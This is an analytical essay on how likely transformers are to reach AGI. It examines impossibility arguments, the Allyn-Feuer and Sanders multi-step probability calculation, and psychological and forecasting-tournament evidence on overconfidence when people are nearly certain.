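
He thought the difference would show when the rules changed. In 2018, Python's developers proposed a construct that lets a program name a value in the middle of a condition. A programmer can look up the rule and start using it, but nothing in a model's training data shows that the construct is legal if the model was trained only on older code. If newer examples include students' mistakes, the model may be unable to distinguish the correct version from the incorrect ones.

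This was a reasonable test in 2022, but it no longer distinguishes people from models. A current model can use the same manual page if it is in the prompt, and programmers routinely supply documentation for software newer than the model's training data.

Veres is right that fluent output doesn't reveal what produced it. That matters much less to a forecast than to psychologists who want to know how people think, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, because an imitation that writes working programs does a programmer's work. To rule out AGI, Veres also needs to show that networks cannot imitate planning and creativity in the same way, and his only evidence is that they struggled with both. Merrill and Sabharwal's results also count against any general claim of impossibility, since a transformer that writes out its steps can in principle follow any set of rules that an ordinary computer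 can follow in a reasonable time.

### The brain as a counterexample

The human brain is usually cited as a counterexample to the claim that no physical mechanism can have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical and argue only that nobody can model it well enough. But evolution produced brains without a model, by keeping variations that worked. Training a neural network is also a search by trial and correction, and developers don't have to write equations for intelligence first.

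Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses a version of this reply against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either many problems that look intractable are actually easy, contrary to what most computer scientists believe, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second possibility is hard to rule out completely, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had happened, but having to assume it still counts heavily against the argument.

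Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, would reject the comparison between brains and computers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that people can see the truth of such statements, so human thought must involve something that no ordinary computer can do. If so, the brain is no evidence that a computer could be intelligent. But Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and people often do. A computer that made mistakes as a good mathematician does could therefore match that mathematician without violating the theorem.

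The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that transformers can achieve it. Brains start with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build, and they keep changing their connections throughout life. A transformer starts from random weights and usually stops learning when its developers release it. Evolution also took place across a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that a company could afford to repeat it.

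If the brain's work is computation, a large enough transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps could in principle do it too. Whether training could find the right weights with the data and computing power people can supply is a separate question. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are really about this question, including some that seem to be about what networks can represent or compute. No theorem answers it for the work people do. People would probably have published failed impossibility proofs whether or not transformers were going to reach AGI, so a forecaster who previously gave transformers a 20% chance of reaching it has little reason to lower that estimate because of those proofs.

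## Does multiplying many necessary steps justify a very low estimate?

Sceptics who have no proof can still argue that AGI needs many things to go right, and that they probably won't all go right in time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains the most detailed published calculation of this kind. Ari Allyn-Feuer was then in charge of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. Both were optimistic enough about AI to build careers on it. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

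The contest's definition of AGI requires a system to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, and to be quick and cheap to train. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including training and any robot body the job needs. They also required such systems to be in wide use by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person that wrote best-selling books and well-cited research papers would fail this test if it needed a very large amount of computing power.

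### The ten conditions

Each probability in the table assumes success on the conditions above it. The last column gives the same authors' rough figures for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms AGI needs | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
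| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not delay AGI past the deadline | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause such a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not cause one | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not cause one | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depressions do not cause one | 95% | 98% |
| **All conditions together** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For 2043, the calculation is:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

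The first five conditions already bring the estimate down to about 1.1%, and the five kinds of delay take it from there to 0.4%.

By 2100 there would be time to train AGIs at a human pace, build the factories and recover from a war, so nearly the same list of steps gives a probability a hundred times as high. Someone who trusts the method should therefore think AGI this century is fairly likely. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% without much thought.

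### Running costs, learning and chips

To get the 16% for running costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations a second. Cotra's model used a figure of about 10^16. Their estimate is much higher because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single real neuron, and because a neuron may compute whether to fire about a hundred times a second, even though it fires only about once.

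In 2023, renting about 4 × 10^14 operations per second of computing power cost a dollar an hour. At that price, matching the lower estimate for the brain, 10^20 operations per second, would have cost about $250,000 an hour, and matching the higher one about $2.5 million.

AGI may need more or less computation than a brain. The paper divides the probability evenly among ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. It also gives a 50% chance that chips will become about ten times as cost-effective and a 40% chance of about a hundred times. For example, if AGI needs 10^17 operations a second and chips improve a hundredfold, it costs $2.50 an hour, and the chance of that combination is 10% × 40%, or 4%. Combinations costing less than $25 an hour count as successes, and their probabilities add up to about 16%. Several others cost almost exactly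 $25, and counting those too would raise the figure to about 25%, so the result depends partly on the choice of bands.

The 40% for learning reflects how people acquire skills. A cook who bakes a hundred soufflés, improving the technique after each one, can't finish much sooner by thinking faster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that if AGIs had to learn every profession this way, training could take 20 to 30 years, and human-level algorithms would not give us AI lawyers and chemists until about 2073. They suggest ways to speed this up, such as realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many machines that share what they learn, but doubt that these would work quickly enough to cover nearly all jobs.

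Critics replied that language models already absorb far more material than a person does, in far less time. Sanders answered that the slow part is the repeated cycle of deploying a system, collecting data and retraining it, rather than the training run itself. This is a good answer for teaching children to swim, but a much weaker one for programming, where a computer can run and mark the exercises.

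The 46% for chips and power is an average across seven levels of need, which the paper treats as equally likely. The lowest is under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and less than one large power plant. The highest is over a billion wafers and more than 10,000 plants. For comparison, the world made about 2 million of the most advanced wafers in 2022. The paper puts the chance of building enough at 98% for the two lowest levels, 86% for the third, 34% for the fourth and almost nothing for the rest.

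### Ten plausible numbers and a tiny product

Multiplying is legitimate as long as each probability takes the earlier successes into account. The identity for route-specific estimates extends to three or more events in the same way:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The result is very sensitive, though, to small changes that all go in the same direction:

| Probability given to each of ten steps | Product |
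|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 63% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Hardly anyone can tell whether the chance of avoiding a long regulatory delay is 80% or 90%. If an estimate multiplies ten steps with that same uncertainty, using 90% instead of 80% for each step raises the result from 11% to 35%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this, writing that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and they predict that few will get above 10%. Setting the probabilities for algorithms, learning and avoiding all five kinds of delay to 100% still gives only 4.4%. That result comes entirely from the estimates for running costs, robots and chips, and substituting other numbers can't show whether those three estimates are right.

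A list in an appendix to the paper has a similar problem. It describes 20 ways in which AGI could fail to transform the world by 2043 and two in which it could succeed, which would make success 9% likely if all 22 were equally probable. The appendix acknowledges that a list with the numbers reversed would suggest 91%.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls the usual misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People divide an outcome into stages, give each a moderate probability without really imagining that the earlier stages went well, and overlook ways to skip a stage. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages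 is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of getting through the sixth should be higher than 50%.

We can see the size of the effect in a made-up example. Suppose AGI needs five technical advances, each with a 50% chance overall. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. Now suppose that AI research goes well in half of all futures, where each advance has a 90% chance, and badly in the other half, where each has a 10% chance. Every advance still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

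0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.30

Each success is evidence that research is going well, so the later steps should get much higher probabilities than they would on their own. A forecaster who allowed for this would give the five steps 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

Several critics thought the paper's first five conditions were connected in this way. Better algorithms lower running costs and reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and useful AI attracts money for factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they had allowed for such connections. When they gave 46% for chips and power, they assumed that companies would build factories far faster than they do today, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise.

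That reply is fair for chips, but the later conditions are less convincing. The paper's 70% for war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips came from. But the earlier conditions already assume that the industry has expanded enormously, so there could well be factories elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the figure might rely too much on where factories stood in 2023. The paper also uses the historical rate for the chance of a depression, although cheap and capable AI would presumably change how an economy behaves. But removing all five kinds of delay would raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so the connections between the technical conditions matter far more.

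Multiplying estimates for each stage does not always mislead. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had based his claim of a fallacy on only two examples, one of them still unsettled, and that businesses forecast sales well by multiplying the shares of customers who reach each stage of a purchase. But businesses can measure those shares by counting customers, and nobody has comparable data for the stages leading to AGI.

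### Ways round a step

A condition belongs in the product only if AGI is impossible without it. Robots are the clearest example of a condition that may not be necessary, because a machine could arrange for people to do physical work, as a manager does. Sanders replied that it would be silly to call all human work automated when everyone except the chief executive still had to go to work. He is right under the contest's definition, but if AGI means doing nearly all cognitive work, robots are unnecessary.

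That looser definition also weakens two more conditions, since a system could do nearly all cognitive work at $100 an hour, or before there were enough chips for it to do a tenth of the world's jobs (the scale the paper uses). Setting the probabilities for robots, running costs and chips to 100% raises the estimate for 2043 from 0.4% to 9%. Those probabilities are somewhat too high, because someone still has to be able to afford to train and run the system. Even so, much of the gap between the paper's figure and the contest judges' lowest figure comes from the definition. Sanders said the paper's estimate would have been higher if AGI had only meant being as smart as a human.

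Algorithms and computing power can also substitute for each other. An inefficient algorithm may work given enough computing power, and a more efficient one may need far less, so there is no single threshold that either must meet. The paper partly allows for this by considering a wide range of computing needs, but it still treats the two as separate obstacles. This makes it easy to miss futures in which great success with one makes up for failure with the other.

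The list also has five kinds of event that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. A war might push governments into a crash programme, and an investment boom could speed up development just as a depression could slow it. One critic added three accelerating events, each with a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, and the overall estimate rose to about 14%. I think 5% seems high, because a single event would have to make up for several missing technologies at once, but even a 1% chance for each gives about 3%, eight times the original estimate. The authors agreed that including such events would be reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers.

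### Counting one difficulty twice

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support their 60% estimate for algorithms partly with the slow progress of self-driving cars, on which companies had spent about $100 billion. A critic pointed out that the cars' computers could do roughly 10^14 operations a second. If driving takes even 1% of the brain, the paper's own estimate implies that it needs at least 10^18. A shortage of computing power would then explain the slow progress, so it would be no evidence that the algorithms were missing too.

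Sanders called the argument excellent but was reluctant to change his estimate, because a car that drives well on familiar routes may cope badly elsewhere. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, using computers that fit in the car. The 10^18 operations a second would take about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023. For driving, at least, the estimate of computation based on the brain seems to have been far too high.

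A similar objection is that wars, pandemics and depressions, which could each delay AGI, can cause one another. The First World War, for example, arguably helped cause the Great Depression and then the Second World War. The authors thought that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century were fairly independent. If such disasters instead tend to occur together, fewer possible futures contain at least one, and the probability of AGI is a little higher.

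### The ten conditions in late 2026

The step on running costs has the lowest of the ten probabilities, and that estimate looks too pessimistic. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, an article checking an earlier AI forecast, the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but algorithmic progress was far faster than they expected, at 200% a year. At that rate, efficiency triples every year and improves a thousandfold in a little over six years. The rate may not last, and savings in training do not always make a model cheaper to run. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the computation AGI needs as an unknown, fixed quantity, and Sanders later said they should have modelled its decline.

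Language models, like driverless cars, cast doubt on the paper's brain estimate. Supplying 10^20 operations a second would take about 100,000 H100 chips, far more than a language model uses to serve an ordinary user. Much skilled cognitive work evidently needs less than a thousandth of the estimate, although the work that models still do badly may need more.

The authors also doubted that early AI would speed up the development of AGI. They pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered steam engines, yet British income per head never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Sanders considered a laboratory with 400 employees. If AI did half their work, they could do the work of 800, which he thought would be great but not "path-breaking". Cotra says AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, though nostalgebraist doubts this. If Cotra is right, that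 is a bigger change than doubling the staff, since experiments also need computing power.

Opinion has moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from a charity that gives career advice, reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace. They had been more sceptical in 2025, so their views change quickly and deserve limited weight. If they are right, self-improving AI is a common cause that could raise several of the paper's probabilities together. It would have the least effect on the physical conditions, because a chip factory takes three to five years to build and better software does not remove the need to pour concrete and install machines.

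Even so, the supply of chips has grown. Grok 4's data centre alone has 200,000, about a fifth of the number of AI chips Nvidia was making each year in early 2023, by the paper's estimate. Investors have changed their minds too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion as a sign that informed people did not expect AGI by 2043, because even a modest chance of owning it should be worth about $10 trillion. Anthropic's valuation was less than a thousandth of that figure, but OpenAI's had reached a twentieth of it, $500 billion, by October 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

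Deliberate delay may have become more likely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. The paper had predicted that pressure for regulation would grow as AI improved. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped the work so far, which raises the combined chance of avoiding all three from 60% to about 65%.

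Suppose we raise algorithms to 80%, learning to 60%, running costs to 50% and chips to 60%, lower the chance of avoiding a regulatory delay to 60%, use 65% for the combined chance of avoiding all three disasters, and leave the rest alone. These are judgements, and the one for learning is especially uncertain. The product is about 3%, more than seven times the original. This keeps the same demanding definition and still includes the robots.

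### A list for the next hundred years

The paper expresses doubt that GPT models will lead to AGI without new breakthroughs, but it does not estimate how likely current technology is to be the route. It gives a 41% chance of AGI by 2100. Combined with that figure, a 1% estimate for AGI from current technology implies that, if AGI arrives by 2100, there is only about a 2.4% chance that current technology is the route. None of the paper's ten conditions bears directly on that 2.4%.

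A calculation for 2126 and for deep learning in general needs a different and shorter list:

- People keep developing AI. Only a permanent halt, or one lasting most of the century, would matter.
- Deep learning, with any additions the definition allows, can learn nearly all cognitive work from data that people can collect.
- Training and running such a system becomes cheap enough for somebody to pay for it.
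- Deep learning gets there before any other kind of technology.

The forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps hold. The fourth step needs particular care, because developers are less likely to abandon a technology that is capable of AGI and becoming affordable.

The probability of each condition should also account for every way of meeting it. If three separate lines of research each have a 20% chance of giving models a lasting memory, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. Positive correlation between them lowers this figure, although it raises the chance of meeting several necessary conditions together. If all three lines depend on the same doubtful idea, the chance that any succeeds may be hardly more than 20%. The calculation should also include events that could speed up AI, as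 well as those that could slow it down.

With only four conditions, a total of 1% requires an average of about 32% for each, and 0.1% requires about 18%. Estimates that low are hard to justify for the first and third conditions over a century. If we give the first 90% and the third 75%, the paper's own figure for running costs by 2100, then a total of 1% requires the other two to multiply to about 1.5%, for example 12% each. A sceptic would have to argue both that deep learning probably can't learn the work and that, even if it can, another technology will almost certainly achieve AGI first. Splitting either claim into smaller steps could make the total look lower without adding any evidence.

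## How often are people right when they are almost certain?

Anyone who gives AGI from current technology a 1% chance is claiming to be 99% sure that it won't happen. Psychologists have studied for decades how often people are right when they feel that sure, and most studies find that people are wrong far more often than they expect. How much more often depends on how hard the question is, what training people have had and whether they regularly find out about their mistakes.

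### A million to one

In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people hundreds of general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. For each question, participants gave the probability that their answer was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

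In a second experiment, participants saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they said which killed more people in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. These odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1, but above that, accuracy rose very little. The table shows how often people were wrong at higher odds. Ranges in the table cover several versions of the experiment, some of which used general-knowledge questions.

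| Stated odds of being right | Share wrong if the odds were accurate | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 12% to 19% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 4% to 10% |

People were wrong less often when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave odds of 100 to 1. But their error rate was only about three to seven times lower, even though the stated odds were 10,000 times higher.

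To check whether the participants had misunderstood odds, the experimenters gave another group a twenty-minute lecture on the subject and a chart for converting odds into probabilities. This group still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been accurate.

To check whether people were taking the task seriously, the experimenters asked 42 of them whether they would bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, and 39 said yes. Together they would have lost more than $140. In a final version, the experimenters played the bets but didn't collect the losses. Of 19 people, 13 agreed to play, and all 13 lost between $1 and $11.

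The frequency of different causes of death is rather hard to judge because newspapers cover murders and accidents much more than strokes or diabetes, so people can easily mistake a vivid memory for knowledge of how common something is. But much of what people know about AI also comes from striking demonstrations and failures, so the comparison with AI forecasts isn't far-fetched.

People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. In a set of studies with nearly 15,000 judgements, participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right number. The right number fell outside the range 32% of the time.

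Learning more does not necessarily help either. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a patient's life story in four instalments, with the same multiple-choice questions after each. Their confidence rose with every instalment, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. Someone who has read many articles about the limits of language models, or about their successes, may likewise have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

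On easy questions, though, people are often underconfident. Plous reports that this tends to happen when they answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experiments are therefore a warning about overconfidence on hard questions, and whether deep learning can lead to AGI within a century is surely a hard question.

### Events that experts called impossible

Like volunteers answering trivia, experts on world politics are often wrong when they are almost certain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years collecting 82,361 probability estimates from 284 of these experts. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not.

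The 15% has to be interpreted carefully because Tetlock's experts used a scale with steps of ten percentage points. In one part of the project, some of them complained that this was too coarse for unlikely events, and he told them to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so an answer of "impossible" could come from someone who meant 4%. Even if they had all meant 5%, the events would have happened three times as often as they expected. But an expert who meant 0.1% had to give the same answer as one who meant 4%, so the result doesn't show whether the most confident experts did any better.

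In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and his co-authors complain that reviewers have often exaggerated how badly his experts did. The paper scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, for periods of up to 25 years, about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than non-specialists, and better than a rule that was given the actual frequency of proliferation in advance. Their stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by only four or five percentage points. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists. The samples were very small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), but the results are some evidence that people can make useful forecasts about the next 25 years.

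They are less reassuring about very low estimates. An error of four percentage points hardly matters for an estimate of 50%, but it could mean that an estimate of 1% should have been 5%.

A much larger study tested people whose jobs involve judging uncertain threats. Nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. If they had made every judgement less confidently, 96% of the officials would have scored better.

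The officials were off by 33 points when they said 90%, and by 22 points when they said 10%. They were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. This helps the sceptic a little, because calling AGI unlikely is the kind of judgement the officials made less badly. But it doesn't help much, because the statements they gave a 10% chance were true about a third of the time.

These were quick survey answers, and slower work may produce better ones. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made about the Middle East as part of their job, and found that the analysts were underconfident, meaning their probabilities were not extreme enough. An estimate that someone has spent months on therefore deserves more trust than a quick survey answer, although the Canadian result comes from a single office.

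### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Some people are routinely well calibrated. When American weather forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Plous also mentions professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, and all three groups regularly find out whether they were right. The claim about expert bridge players comes from a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, which also found that amateur players were overconfident. In another study, doctors diagnosing pneumonia were badly overconfident, so professional experience isn't enough to make people well calibrated.

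Feedback and a little training can also improve the judgement of people who don't forecast for a living. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting competition run by the American intelligence services. The volunteers predicted, for example, whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date, and saw their scores as questions closed. On average they were 65.4% sure of their predictions and were right 63.3% of the time. One hour of training roughly halved their overconfidence over the following year. Even two minutes of training made a noticeable difference among the NATO officials.

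The volunteers were most overconfident when they were completely certain. Predictions made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time. Training and teamwork did not remove this drop. Moore and colleagues attribute much of it to bold forecasts made soon after a question opened, when little information was available. They compare these forecasters to baseball players who risk striking out by swinging for a home run.

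The choice of questions probably made people who were certain look less accurate than they usually are. The organisers left out any question whose answer seemed more than 90% certain at the start, so a volunteer who was sure of the answer on the first day was disagreeing with people who had looked at the question and judged the answer uncertain. In ordinary life, people are certain of thousands of things, such as where they live, and are nearly always right.

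Forecasting AGI is much more like answering the competition's questions than like knowing where you live, since well-informed people disagree about it. Forecasters also get hardly any feedback, because so few forecasts about AGI have reached their deadlines. They can only practise on questions that resolve sooner and hope that the skill carries over.

### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many such questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, and by the middle of 2025 it could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on mathematics and language tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right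 and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

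People quote the olympiad result most, but on its own it proves little, since events given a 2.3% probability do sometimes happen. Forecasters had also predicted the year in which AI would first win gold, a question more likely to be settled early if AI progressed quickly. If gold had taken until 2035, nobody would be discussing their answers yet.

The four results are harder to dismiss together. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they were not independent, because better language models raised scores on all four. A forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four. The results are therefore better evidence of one large mistake about AI than of general overconfidence.

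The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000 tonnes, but the machines removed about 10,000. A sceptic who expected admired technologies to fall short of their supporters' hopes would have been right in both cases.

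The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all six of these questions. Their caution made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's and seems to have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

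The success of the no-change rule gives the sceptic some support. Many of the questions were about dramatic events, most of which did not happen, and someone who routinely predicts that dramatic events won't happen is usually right. But the rule did well because much of the world changes slowly, and AI was changing quickly in 2022. A prediction of no change would have been wrong on all four AI questions. The rule is also much less useful over a century, since very few technologies stay the same for that long.

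The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so deferring to the most accurate forecasters would not settle how large those risks are. These beliefs were about danger rather than when or how AGI would arrive, but they give no reason to think that short-term accuracy would identify the best forecasters of AGI. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's test scores also gave AGI a high probability by 2100, so their mistake is not a direct reason to distrust people who think it will never arrive.

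### Do forecasters usually underestimate AI?

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at 69 questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Metaculus users had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

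He did find signs of overconfidence, because the forecasters gave far too little probability to very disappointing outcomes. When a forecast was too optimistic, the actual outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the two.

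A later survey, of people enthusiastic about AI, had different results. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or on X, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they predicted most of the test scores fairly well. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low on a computer security test (62%, against a best score of 82%) and too high on a software repair test (88%, against 80.9%).

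They did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annual revenues of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of results did almost nothing to settle their disagreement. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. For example, a sceptic who thinks tests are a poor measure of general intelligence could predict every score correctly and remain just as sceptical.

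### Famous mistakes

The best-known failed predictions about AI are overoptimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

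Sceptics have made poor predictions too. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane said it would be very hard to program a computer to turn left across oncoming traffic, and by 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads. In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, maybe longer, before a computer could beat people at the board game Go. It took nineteen years, though Hut had said "might", so he was not claiming to be nearly certain.

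People remember these predictions because they failed, so such stories can't show how often confident people are wrong about AI, or whether one side is wrong more often than the other. If experts make 1,000 confident predictions and 990 come true, someone who collects the ten failures will have a list on which every confident prediction failed. Nobody now quotes the many people who said in 1997 that computers would not be writing good novels by 2000. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar distinction between anecdotes about spectacular flops and systematic evidence. Davidson's list of research projects has the opposite bias, because it includes only successes.

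When a confident prediction fails, even disastrously, we can't tell from that failure alone whether the estimate was bad or the forecaster was unlucky. In an example from Plous, Ukraine's power minister put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years, two months before the Chernobyl disaster. There were about 400 reactors in the world, so if he meant a single reactor and was exactly right about all of them, there would still be a meltdown somewhere every 25 years or so. Whoever was in charge of that reactor would look like a fool, even though the estimate was correct.

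Long deadlines make the selection bias worse. An early success could disprove Hut's hundred-year estimate at any time, as one did in 2016, but nobody could have confirmed it before 2097. AI research is only seventy years old, so every prediction made in that time that AI would fail to do something for a century has either been proved wrong or is still open. Predictions that AI will do something by a certain date can come true early but cannot fail until the date has passed, which biases the count in their favour. A fair count would start from a list of all the century-long predictions made before, say, 1976, including the dull ones, and would count those not yet disproved as well as those that have been.

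## How much should the chance of a mistaken argument raise the estimate?

A forecaster can reason carefully to a probability of 0.1% and still be wrong to believe it, because the reasoning may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the estimate itself. The paper is about physics experiments that might destroy the Earth, but the point applies to any argument that something is extremely unlikely.

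Such an argument gives the probability of an event X on the assumption that the argument itself (A) is sound. The probability of X also depends on what happens if A is unsound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

We can call P(X given not A) the fallback estimate. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and the fallback estimate (the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed) is also 1 in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

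Now suppose an argument gives AGI from current technology a 0.1% chance by 2126. A forecaster trusts the argument at 95% and would otherwise think AGI by this route as likely as not:

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 ≈ 0.026

The forecaster's estimate should therefore be 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term. If the argument gave a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the total would fall only to 2.5%.

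The table shows the largest chance of error that still allows a given total, even if a sound argument would rule AGI out completely.

| Fallback estimate | For a total of 1% | For a total of 0.1% | For a total of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | any | 10% | 2% |

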